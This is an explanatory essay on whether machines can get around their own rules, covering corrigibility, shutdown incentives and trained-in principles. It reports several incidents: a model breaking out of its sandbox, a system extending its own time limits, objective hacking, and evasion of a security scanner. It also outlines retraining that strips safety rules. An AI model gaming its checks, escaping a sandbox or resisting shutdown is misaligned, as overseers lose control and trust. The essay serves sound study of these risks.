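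His most serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while destroying the country. He concluded that people who use a machine too fast to interrupt had better make sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

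Arthur Samuel of IBM replied in *Science* that September. He had written a checkers program that learned, as Wiener noted in a later book, *God and Golem, Inc*. According to the excerpts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or ones the machine derives from them by rules the programmer supplied. Samuel granted that a program might change its rules, and that one machine might even design another with greater abilities, but only after somebody had instructed it how to proceed. He argued that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either that magic is real or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

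Samuel's claim that nothing comes out that hasn't been put in can mean two things. The first is that everything a machine does follows from its program and data, which is right apart from malfunctions, an exception Samuel mentioned. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, likewise described a computer's conclusions as the logical consequences of what people feed into it. The second is that the programmer knows what will come out, which doesn't follow from the first. People can know the axioms of geometry without knowing all the theorems, and a programmer who could foresee every move of a checkers program would be unlikely to lose to it.

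The override objection depends only on this gap between what people tell a machine to do and what they foresee. Suppose the hospital tells the machine to write routines that free beds, and to keep the ones that draw the fewest complaints. One routine moves alert patients at night, and 30 of the first 100 complain. Another moves confused patients, and only 2 complain, because most of the others can't. The machine keeps the second routine and writes more like it. Samuel could trace each step back to the hospital's instructions, and he would be right that the machine has no will. But the hospital would still have a program that unintentionally disturbs its most helpless patients.

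Samuel's reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks that a machine will develop wants of its own. Wiener gave him some reason to read the argument that way. He wrote that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together, compared advanced machines with clever slaves, and revived the writer Samuel Butler's prophecy that machines would come to dominate people. But most of Wiener's examples don't require the machine to have a will. He had already predicted that machines would do what people ask, not what they ought to ask, in a 1949 draft for the *New York Times* quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*.

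Two decades later, in comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still accused him of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and of blaming computers for human failings. But he approved of Wiener's 1952 view that machines are dangerous because they embody people's own stupidities and shortcomings, not because they have an independent will. The hospital's complaint rule is one such stupidity. Samuel had thus accepted much of what the override objection depends on, though he drew a far more cheerful conclusion about computers.

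### The reference monitor

By the early 1970s, engineers were working on a related problem because the US Air Force wanted computers that many people could use at once, including people without clearance to see the secret files on them. The contractor James P. Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which became the standard approach, in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). He was concerned about the "malicious user threat" (quoted in Digital Guardian's *A Tribute to a Change Agent*), meaning a user who exploits flaws in a system's design or construction.

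A reference monitor stands between programs and everything they might use. When a program requests to read a file or send a message, the monitor looks up whether the program has permission, and grants or refuses the request. The monitor must check every request, be impossible for any program to alter, and be small enough for engineers to verify that it works. Weissman's *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* describes an earlier shared computer that kept its security controls separate from the rest of its software so that people could scrutinise them.

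Engineers often combine such a monitor with privilege separation, which means dividing a system into parts and giving each part only the access its job requires. The part of the admissions machine that writes routines, for instance, could not install them. A new routine would start with no access and could gain only the access the hospital had approved for it.

| Requirement | Premise it attacks | What it leaves open |
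|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | The supervising program does not test the act | Acts outside the monitor's reach |
| Tamper-proof | The new program has access to the rules or the checker | Changes by people who are allowed to make them |
| Small enough to verify | The supervising program cannot judge the act, where the cause is a mistake in its own code | Bad rules, and programs whose effects nobody can predict |
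| Privilege separation | The new program has enough access to matter | Harm through access that the program needs for its job |

These measures help a great deal against tampering. If the monitor really is out of reach, the machine can't delete the rule about patients with nobody at home, even if deleting it would help free beds. But the measures don't stop the machine from writing programs or change its tendency to write harmful ones.

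They also help with successor programs, because the hospital can attach the monitor to the bed register instead of to the machine. Then any program that tries to change a bed assignment has to pass the monitor, whoever or whatever wrote it. This includes a routine on the porters' computer, as long as it needs the register. If the porters would move a patient based on a printed list, the routine wouldn't need the register and could bypass the monitor.

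The monitor is a program, so it can keep pace with the machine, which answers part of Wiener's worry about speed. The hospital could also make the monitor hold each new routine for a day before it runs. This would give people time to object, though at two reviews a day they still could not catch up with 480 routines.

The requirement that the monitor be small is harder to meet. An engineer who reads 50 lines of code an hour can read 2,000 lines in a 40-hour week, but would need 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, to read a million. A program can be short if it only looks up whether a routine may write to the bed register, but one that judges whether a discharge is safe has to include medical knowledge, predict falls and take account of people's homes, and nobody can verify all of that by reading the code.

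A hospital can use a large program to evaluate a discharge and a small one to block any action the large program hasn't approved. Engineers can then verify that the machine can't bypass the large program, but they still can't verify that the large program's decisions are right. The desire for speed adds to the temptation to check less thoroughly. Weissman wanted a mechanism that people could check, but he chose between technical solutions mainly by how well the system performed.

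The monitor does almost nothing about options that nobody has listed. When the machine requests a hotel booking, the monitor checks that the machine may book hotel rooms and grants the request. It also grants each ward move, unless somebody has thought to limit those moves.

### People who change the rules

A tamper-proof monitor prevents the machine from editing the rules, but hospital staff must still be able to edit them when priorities change, and they could use that access to corrupt the rules. For example, a manager who is short of beds could remove the extra weight that kept the old woman in hospital, and the monitor would enforce the changed rules just as reliably.

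Editable ethical rules could even make a machine more dangerous if someone malicious controlled it, because following the rules requires a good model of what harms people. If somebody made Winfield's robot prefer the most dangerous move, it would be much better at steering people into holes than a robot that could not predict danger to them.

This means that the hospital needs to protect the rules against its own staff as well as against the machine. It isn't a reason to do without such rules, since a person with full control of a machine can usually make it do harm even without them. The hospital could require two people to approve every change and keep a record that neither can erase. If one editor in a hundred would approve a corrupt change, two who decided independently would both approve it only once in 10,000 times, but two employees who answer to the same manager don't decide independently.

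The machine may also influence the people who edit its rules. Wiener suspected that a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome often dominated the actions of a less intelligent master. The admissions machine could similarly influence staff who rely on its forecasts when they revise the rules. Suppose it forecasts that relaxing the discharge rule would save 40 lives a year, and nobody can check the figure. The staff might relax the rule through the proper procedure, and neither the monitor nor the record of changes would show anything wrong. This could happen even if the machine had no aim beyond making forecasts and had made a mistake.

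### The case for not building such machines

Another answer to the objection is that nobody needs to build an autonomous machine that modifies itself or writes its own successors. Samuel's reply supports this answer, because if a machine will design another only after people have instructed it how to proceed, people can decline to instruct it. Some researchers, however, wanted to give that instruction. Good proposed teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it to design a larger one. Wiener, by contrast, called it naive to assume that the faster people put new powers to use, the better.

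The position is strongest for narrow jobs. A programmer could keep the hospital's bed planning up to date by revising a fixed program every autumn, which might take less time than reviewing all the routines that a strict checker rejects. The position is weaker where people want the machine because they can't write the programs themselves.

How much the hospital would give up also depends on what counts as self-modification. A complete ban would cover even the checkers program, which only adjusted its weights. The hospital could train a machine, test it and then stop it from learning, but the machine's forecasts would grow less accurate as patients and treatments changed. A milder rule would let the machine adjust its weights within fixed limits but not add factors or write software. The hospital would have to set the limits carefully, because a small change in one weight can decide who gets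 dialysis.

Restraint by one builder may achieve little if others go ahead. This is a serious problem for weapons, because a country that holds back still faces the machines of countries that don't. That is one reason to want a general ban like the one Englert and his co-authors favoured. The problem matters much less for the hospital, whose patients are safer without a self-modifying admissions machine whatever the next town's hospital installs.

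The hospital's restraint would prevent the machine from rewriting its rules or producing successor programs. But a machine that never changes and writes no software could still put the old woman in the hotel, and the hospital could write a rule against that only after finding out about it.

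## Whether a machine would have reason to remove its rules

A machine that could get round its rules may never do so. Accidents can produce an ungoverned program whatever the machine's goals are, but whether the machine would look for one depends on how it scores its options. If it carries out whichever option scores highest, it has a reason to remove a rule whenever removing it leads to a higher score. It can have such a reason without the kind of will that Samuel said machines lack.

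### Ten points against six

Suppose the admissions machine scores each week's plan by the number of beds it frees. A plan that sends frail patients home alone scores 10, but the supervising program vetoes it because it breaks a rule. The machine instead carries out the best permitted plan, which arranges visits from nurses and scores 6. The rule therefore lowers the machine's score by 4 points, and removing it is worth up to that much, less any points lost in the attempt and an allowance for the risk of failure.

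That risk can outweigh the gain. Suppose the machine loses 1 point for making an attempt, and if the attempt fails, the hospital switches it off for the week, which scores 0. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the machine's expected score is 10*p* − 1, which is more than the 6 it scores with its rules in place only if *p* is above 0.7. But if the machine is planning for a year, a successful attempt gains 4 points a week for 52 weeks, while a failed one still loses only a week's work. The attempt is then worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.03. The same penalty may therefore fail to deter a machine that plans far ahead.

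An internal constraint changes how the machine scores its plans. If the machine's own goals subtract 100 points for the harm, the forbidden plan scores 10 − 100 = −90. Writing a program that would carry out the plan also scores −90, because it leads to the same harm. The machine would gain nothing by disabling the supervising program, since it would still choose the plan worth 6.

This protection depends on how accurately the machine forecasts harm. If it thinks a plan has probability *q* of causing the harm, the plan scores 10 − 100*q*, which is more than 6 whenever *q* is below 4 per cent. A machine that mistakenly puts the risk at 1 per cent will go ahead, even though its goals count heavily against harm.

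Designers can also penalize the wrong thing. Flags are much easier to count than harms to patients, so designers might subtract 100 points whenever the supervising program flags a plan. A harmful plan that the program doesn't flag then scores 10 again.

| Arrangement | Harmful plan that the checker catches | Harmful plan that the checker misses | Best permitted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| External veto | blocked | 10 | 6 |
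| Penalty for the harm | −90 | −90 | 6 |
| Penalty for being flagged | −90 | 10 | 6 |

The machine with the penalty for flags may seem to behave perfectly in every test, because the testers see only flagged plans. It has the same reason to find plans the checker misses as the machine under a veto does.

### Restraint and consent

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, argued that designers are wrong to concentrate on restraining a machine. Designers with this "adversarial attitude", as he called it, picture the machine as a resentful servant and add safeguards against things it would do only long after its goals had gone wrong. He thought people resent domination because tribal politics helped to determine which of their ancestors ate and had children, a history that machines don't share. A machine might still do terrible things, but he argued that "you've already lost" by the time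 its goals favour them.

Yudkowsky distrusted rules that programmers simply insert, because a self-modifying machine can inspect its own program and remove them. The presence of a line of code shows only that somebody once thought it was a good idea, and the machine may delete the line if its goals give it no further reason to keep it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted features that the machine would write again if they disappeared, such as a rule against concealing anything from the programmers. A machine that aims to be free of faults, and knows that programmers find faults by watching it, can work out why it should have this rule.

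Yudkowsky still wanted safeguards, but ones the machine would agree to. Suppose a safeguard loses 1 point if the machine's goals are sound and gains 200 if they have gone wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they have gone wrong, the average gain is 0.01 × 200 = 2 points and the average loss is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so a machine with sound goals should accept the safeguard. Such a machine would recommend the same safeguard for another untested machine, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for it to make an exception of itself. One of his suggestions was a "flight recorder" that saves a readable copy of the machine's reasoning where the machine can't alter it, so that an intention to hide something would be recorded before the machine could hide it.

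A machine whose goals have already gone wrong has no such reason to agree. Yudkowsky accepted that it probably wouldn't care about a rule against concealment. The machine therefore has to help build the safeguard while its goals are still sound, and the safeguard has to withstand a later version of the machine. This again requires a tamper-proof monitor.

### Why a machine would protect its goals

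If the hospital does give the machine good goals, there is an argument that it will keep them. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, claimed that almost all systems that act roughly like rational economic agents will protect their utility functions, the measures by which they score outcomes. Such a system uses its current goals to judge every action, including a change to those goals. If its goals changed, it would usually do less to achieve the current ones, so it scores the change badly.

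*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Similarly, an admissions machine that subtracts 100 points for harm would refuse an update that removed the penalty. It would predict that the update would lead it to send frail patients home alone, which scores −90 under its present goals.

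If an external veto enforces the rule, the same argument should worry the hospital. The machine would protect its goal of freeing beds, and that goal gives it a reason to remove the rule.

Omohundro also allowed for exceptions. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a company's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Both would change their goals because refusing would be even worse by the standard of their present goals. A machine with good values could give them up for the same reason. If it expects to prevent 100 points of harm with its present goals, 60 with weaker ones and none if somebody scraps it, then a credible threat to scrap it would make it accept the weaker goals.

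### Three ways to judge a change

Omohundro's argument assumes that a system judges its future by its present goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined what happens when a system does not do this. In their model, an agent acts on the world at each step and can also choose the policy or the utility function it will have at the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later utilities by a factor of γ per step of delay. A utility of 1 at every step gives a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

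In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function, by typing a command, with one that always returns 1. Suppose it would average a reward of 0.5 a step, or 5 in total, by playing properly, but only 0.1 a step, or 1 in total, if its utility no longer depended on its moves.

| Type of agent | How it judges the command | Value of typing it | Value of playing on |
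|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the utility function it will have afterwards | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | by its present utility function, but expecting to play as before | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | by its present utility function, expecting to play as the changed agent would | 1 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. Everitt and his co-authors worry that it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no preference either way, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps playing chess. Everitt and his co-authors prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it changes to will also choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches.

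*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had earlier proved that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain would leave its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues drop the requirement of a strict gain, so their result holds even if the agent chooses arbitrarily between equally good options. Their result also means designers needn't penalise self-modification as such. A realistic admissions machine could rewrite its code to run faster and would still refuse a rewrite that made it careless of patients.

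The theorem has limits that matter for the hospital. It assumes the agent knows what each modification would do, and a machine faced with a million lines of new code may not know. It also doesn't cover changes to the evidence the utility function uses. The realistic chess player won't change what it values, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. If the admissions machine's goals are based on harms in the hospital's records rather than actual harms to patients, it could keep those goals and stop the records from showing any harm.

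### Goals that nobody can correct

A realistic agent protects mistaken goals as well as good ones. If the hospital set the penalty for harm at 1 point when it meant 100, the harmful plan scores 10 − 1 = 9, and the machine carries it out. Correcting the penalty would make the machine choose the plan worth 6 instead, so by its present goals it would lose 3 points a week. Everitt and his co-authors add that a machine whose goals are supposed to improve as it learns may change itself so that it no longer learns, because it too would judge the later goals by its present ones.

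In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build a machine without this incentive. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it. At a minimum, it lets its programmers change it or switch it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. When it modifies itself, it also preserves their ability to correct it, and any new agents it builds are corrigible too, which would include every successor program.

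A penalty for deceiving the programmers could fail the way the rule against sending the old woman home alone did, because the machine would search for ways to mislead them that don't count as "deception". Soares and his co-authors compare adding such a penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. They would prefer a machine that never searches for ways to mislead its programmers, even if the search would find none.

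Researchers have studied a small version of the problem, a machine with a shutdown button. Suppose the machine gets 6 points for running normally and 2 points for shutting down when somebody presses the button. With an even chance of a press, the machine's expected score is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 points. If it can lose 1 point by telling a lie that ensures the staff won't press the button, its score rises to 6 − 1 = 5, so it lies. Raising the shutdown award to 10 creates the opposite problem, because the machine can then gain by alarming the staff until they press the button.

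An award of exactly 6 would remove both incentives, but the value of normal running keeps changing as the machine works. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed making an AI indifferent to such an event. In his scenario, someone holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against people. An AI that cares about the outcome has a reason to seize the detonator.

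Soares and colleagues analysed a version of this in which the machine receives a compensating payment if somebody presses the button. For each action *a*, the payment is

*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | no press; *a*] − E[U_S | press; *a*]

U_N measures how well the machine does its normal work, U_S measures how well it shuts down, and E is the expected value. The term added to U_S gives the machine the same expected value whether or not the button is pressed. The machine therefore has no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and it shuts down if one comes.

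But the compensation also removes any reason to build programs that can be shut down. Suppose the machine can write a ward-moving routine with a stop command, which scores 6.00 for normal work, or leave the command out and score 6.01 because the routine runs slightly faster. If somebody presses the button, the routine without the command scores −1,000 on U_S and receives 1,006.01 in compensation, while the routine with it scores 0 and receives 6.00. The totals are still 6.01 and 6.00, so the machine leaves out the stop command to gain 0.01 points.

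Indifference also fails because the machine acts as if nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points to the machine if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The machine could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the machine values this arrangement at 10. The arm doesn't change the coin, but the machine treats it as if it prevented tails. A machine that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after a bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

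Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with successors, but according to Soares and his co-authors, it makes agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. They concluded that nobody had solved even the shutdown problem. Ten years later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proved that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five of their criteria across a class of problems where the agent can shut down or can rewire its own rewards. The rewiring replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary one. An agent that chooses it resembles Everitt's hedonistic agent. The proof applies to designs with a single reward stream and does not rule out those that keep safety separate from the task.

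It's also unclear what a corrigible machine should do. If the admissions machine stops halfway through a transfer, it may leave a patient without a bed on either ward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the problem relative to particular circumstances. It also drops the condition that a machine must not bring about its own shutdown, because a machine about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to ask to be shut down.

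### A machine that is unsure what people want

The indifferent machine treats a press of the button as an event to be compensated for. A person who presses it usually has a reason, and a machine could learn from that. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise what a human values without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

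Suppose the admissions machine estimates that a discharge has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to the people concerned and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Discharging the patient at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average. If a doctor knows which case it is and always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points, because she blocks the bad discharges. The machine therefore serves its own goal better by leaving her in control.

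The machine has less reason to wait if the doctor makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, she blocks some good discharges and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*. This is more than the value of acting, which is 1, as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. If the machine is instead 99 per cent sure that the discharge is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it waits only if she errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If it is completely certain, even an error rate of one in a million gives it a reason to bypass her.

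Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the child doesn't, so showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But a machine that was wrongly confident in its goals would reason the same way about competent adults.

Designers could make the machine less certain than its evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful, and the loss would grow with the number of options it had. Later papers studied when a machine still has reason to defer to humans. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the machine learns from a human who may be only partly rational, and it leaves its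 off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

A machine may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational doctor if the two have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines this problem. Suppose the machine knows that an infection is spreading on the ward, which makes going home the safer choice, while the doctor has only the patient's notes and would sensibly block the discharge. The machine then expects to do better by bypassing her. Telling her about the infection would probably work in this case, but according to the paper, simple attempts to restore the incentive to defer can backfire. If the human is rational and has all the information, the machine can always defer.

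Also, the machine in the game can learn what the human values only from the switch. A machine that can learn in other ways might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

Soares and his co-authors raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty, which is that a machine may be uncertain about the wrong question. Programmers might build a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it will accept evidence about that, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the machine already aims at what the human values and treats her decision as evidence about it, so designers would first have to build a machine that does both.

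### Could reason supply the ethics?

If programmers can't write the right goals, perhaps a sufficiently intelligent machine would find them for itself. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) argue that a truly autonomous agent has to be ethical. They draw on deontological ethics, which judges actions by duties and principles, and hold that ethics is part of what makes an agent autonomous. In their view, people fear autonomous machines because they mistakenly think autonomy means setting one's own agenda free of all constraints, including ethical ones.

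Such an argument might use Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. Suppose the admissions machine falsifies the bed register to get patients moved. If every machine falsified registers whenever it helped, nobody would believe a register, and falsifying one would achieve nothing. The machine's reason therefore fails the test, and an agent that acts only on reasons that pass it won't falsify the register.

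The conclusion may well follow from this definition of autonomy, but the hospital can't tell from the definition which kind of machine it has bought. A machine that falsifies the register would not be autonomous in Hooker and Kim's sense, yet it would still write programs and discharge patients without asking anyone. Their argument gives designers a goal, but it doesn't show that making a machine more intelligent or supervising it less will make it autonomous in this sense.

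An ultra-intelligent machine might be able to infer ethics from examples, as Good thought, and still not act on what it learned. A successful swindler understands honesty well, because he has to predict what honest people will believe. The admissions machine might predict with 99 per cent accuracy which discharges ethicists would condemn, but if its goals count only free beds, the plan to send frail patients home alone still scores 10. The machine could even use its knowledge of ethics to word the plan so that it sounds acceptable.

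Some philosophers would object that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. On that view, the machine hasn't judged the plan wrong but has only predicted what other people would say. Even if that description is right, it doesn't protect the patients. Hooker and Kim's machine and Good's both need goals that give weight to the principles they discover.

### Principles trained into language models

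Developers train a modern language model to predict huge amounts of text and then train it further to behave as they want. Its dispositions are spread across billions of learned numbers, not written by anyone as a utility function, so the theorems about ideal agents apply to it only loosely. Developers do try to give it internal constraints, though, and some developers start from written principles.

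Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described one method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle and revises it, and the developers then train the model on the revised answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices supply the reward for further training. Unlike a separate classifier that screens conversations, this method changes the model that produces the answers.

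In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which explains the reasons for most of its principles. Anthropic asks the model not to undermine human oversight, even where its broader ethical views would favour doing so, because training is imperfect and could leave a model with mistaken values that it doesn't recognise. This is close to what Soares and his co-authors wanted, but Anthropic relies on training and explanation, whereas they looked for a utility function and a proof that it would work.

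Training of this kind rewards answers that look right to the grader. A model may learn to avoid harm or to avoid answers the grader would mark down, and its behaviour will be the same in both cases wherever the grader is reliable. The last two rows of the table of plans differ in the same way, but here nobody can look up which row applies to the model.

Later training can also change the values. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so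 the code alone doesn't explain it. The version that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50 per cent in some models.

The damage may be easy to repair once somebody notices it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. But the damage can be hard to notice. Betley and his co-authors also trained a model that gave the bad answers only when the prompt contained a specific trigger, so tests without the trigger would have missed them.

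Deliberately removing a model's rules takes even less. In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft describe a method that needs only one harmful prompt, such as a request for a fake news article that would cause panic. The model writes several answers, another model scores them by how fully they comply, and training reinforces the answers that score well. This made fifteen models of moderate size much more willing to help with many other kinds of harmful request, while leaving their general abilities largely intact. Rules trained into a model therefore offer little protection against anyone who can retrain it.

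Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They found that models given further training tend to drift back towards the behaviour they learned from their original training text, which is far larger than the set of examples used to teach them values. If that is right, values should last longer when a model learns them earlier. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training text of fairly small models. The share of misaligned choices in their tests fell from 45 to 9 per cent. Later stages of training reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it.

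A hospital that used a language model for admissions would itself be training the model further each time it updated it on the past winter's decisions. Those decisions might include many early discharges that tired staff had approved without comment, much as Betley's examples included insecure code with no mention of its flaws. The hospital would therefore need to repeat its tests of the model's conduct after every update, including tests unrelated to admissions or discharges.

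## What program-writing systems have been observed to do

For more than forty years, people have reported programs that got around limits by writing or changing code. Nearly all the reports come from people who built or tested the system and wrote about it because something had gone wrong. Few of the early reports counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

### A heuristic that credited itself

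In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built EURISKO, a program that searched for new ideas in mathematics, chip design and war games. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as generalising any operation that had often succeeded. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the program stored its heuristics in the same form as everything else it worked on, so one heuristic could write, edit or delete another.

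Each heuristic had a worth on a scale up to 1,000, and other things being equal, EURISKO chose the ones with higher worth. It also recorded the source of each idea. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's account of the project, these records all listed Lenat at first, but more and more of them later listed a heuristic.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat's team couldn't see what was so good about it, so they monitored it. Whenever EURISKO made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

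Lenat found this hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Small size and protection from tampering are two of the features of a reference monitor.

A program that generates many variants and keeps the high-scoring ones will keep a variant that raises its own score, however that variant arose, so H59 didn't need any desire for credit. Lenat describes only one such heuristic, and it affected nothing outside the program.

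Most of EURISKO's other changes to itself harmed the program more than they weakened any limit on it. One heuristic was to delete all machine-written heuristics because they were terrible, and EURISKO happened to delete that one among the first. Lenat had also let the program edit the code that controlled it, and this always led to bugs.

EURISKO was better at finding options that no rule forbade. In 1981 it designed a fleet for a national war-game tournament with more than a hundred pages of rules. The fleet won without breaking any of them, although nobody on the project had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules in ways that cancelled most of the fleet's unusual features. The changes opened up other combinations, and EURISKO's new fleet won in 1982, again without breaking a rule.

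### A time limit and a test score

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system from the company Sakana AI and two universities that uses language models to carry out machine-learning research, from the first idea to the finished paper. The system writes and runs its own experiments, and the developers set a time limit on them. When an experiment ran over, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the processes multiplied until someone stepped in. In another it saved a copy of its work at every step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

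The developers had asked the system to edit experiment code, and the time limit was in code it could edit. A programmer whose job keeps timing out might well raise the limit too. On the most cautious reading, the system treated the limit as another obstacle to running the code, and no rule covered storage. The developers say this happened "in some cases" but give no rate.

They also admit that the system had minimal direct sandboxing (walling a program off from the rest of the computer). A later account, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), gives the time limit as two hours and describes the setting as a controlled sandbox, which makes the episode sound more like an escape than the original paper does. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) repeats the storage and time-limit cases and still describes the sandboxing as minimal. The episode is therefore little evidence of how such a system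 would behave behind a real barrier.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system designed to change itself. It keeps an archive of coding agents, has them modify their own code, and tests and stores the results, building a family tree of agents. In one experiment, the developers had it work on a fault in which agents sometimes wrote as if they had used a software tool when they had not. To measure this, the developers marked every real use of a tool and searched the agent's ordinary text for the marks, which would appear there only if the agent was imitating a tool.

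One of the resulting agents scored highly on this measure but still had the fault, which the developers call "objective hacking". Another agent reduced the fault somewhat and scored 1.67 without hacking, so the measure sometimes rewarded real improvement. The developers had hidden the scoring code from the agents during self-modification, and hacking was more frequent when the code was left visible.

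Again, selection by score is enough to explain the result. But unlike EURISKO, this system could program well enough to change itself, usually without breaking, and later systems go further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents by how well all their descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it is working. If the measure of performance is wrong, the Huxley-Gödel Machine could favour an entire family of bad agents. Live-SWE-Agent uses its changes immediately, so developers have no time to test them first.

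### A model that posted its results in public

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a test of a model that the company had built to work alone for very long periods and had released only to some of its staff. The model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the public benchmark's instructions were to post on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Its sandbox should have stopped it from posting on GitHub, but after about an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and posted the results publicly.

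The two sets of instructions conflicted, which may explain why the model preferred GitHub, but not why it spent an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox. Earlier models had received the same instructions and given up when the sandbox stopped them. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by a model from Anthropic.

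In another case, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing, while telling the user that it meant to get past the scanner. OpenAI comments that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome is not, which was also the trouble with the fifty ward moves.

OpenAI gives no total number of sessions, so these cases don't show how often the model did such things. The company paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reads the whole course of a session and can stop it. When OpenAI reran a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the missed ones to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would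 have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The reruns could not reproduce the earlier situations exactly, so some of the improvement may be chance. In the several weeks between restoring access and publishing the report, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

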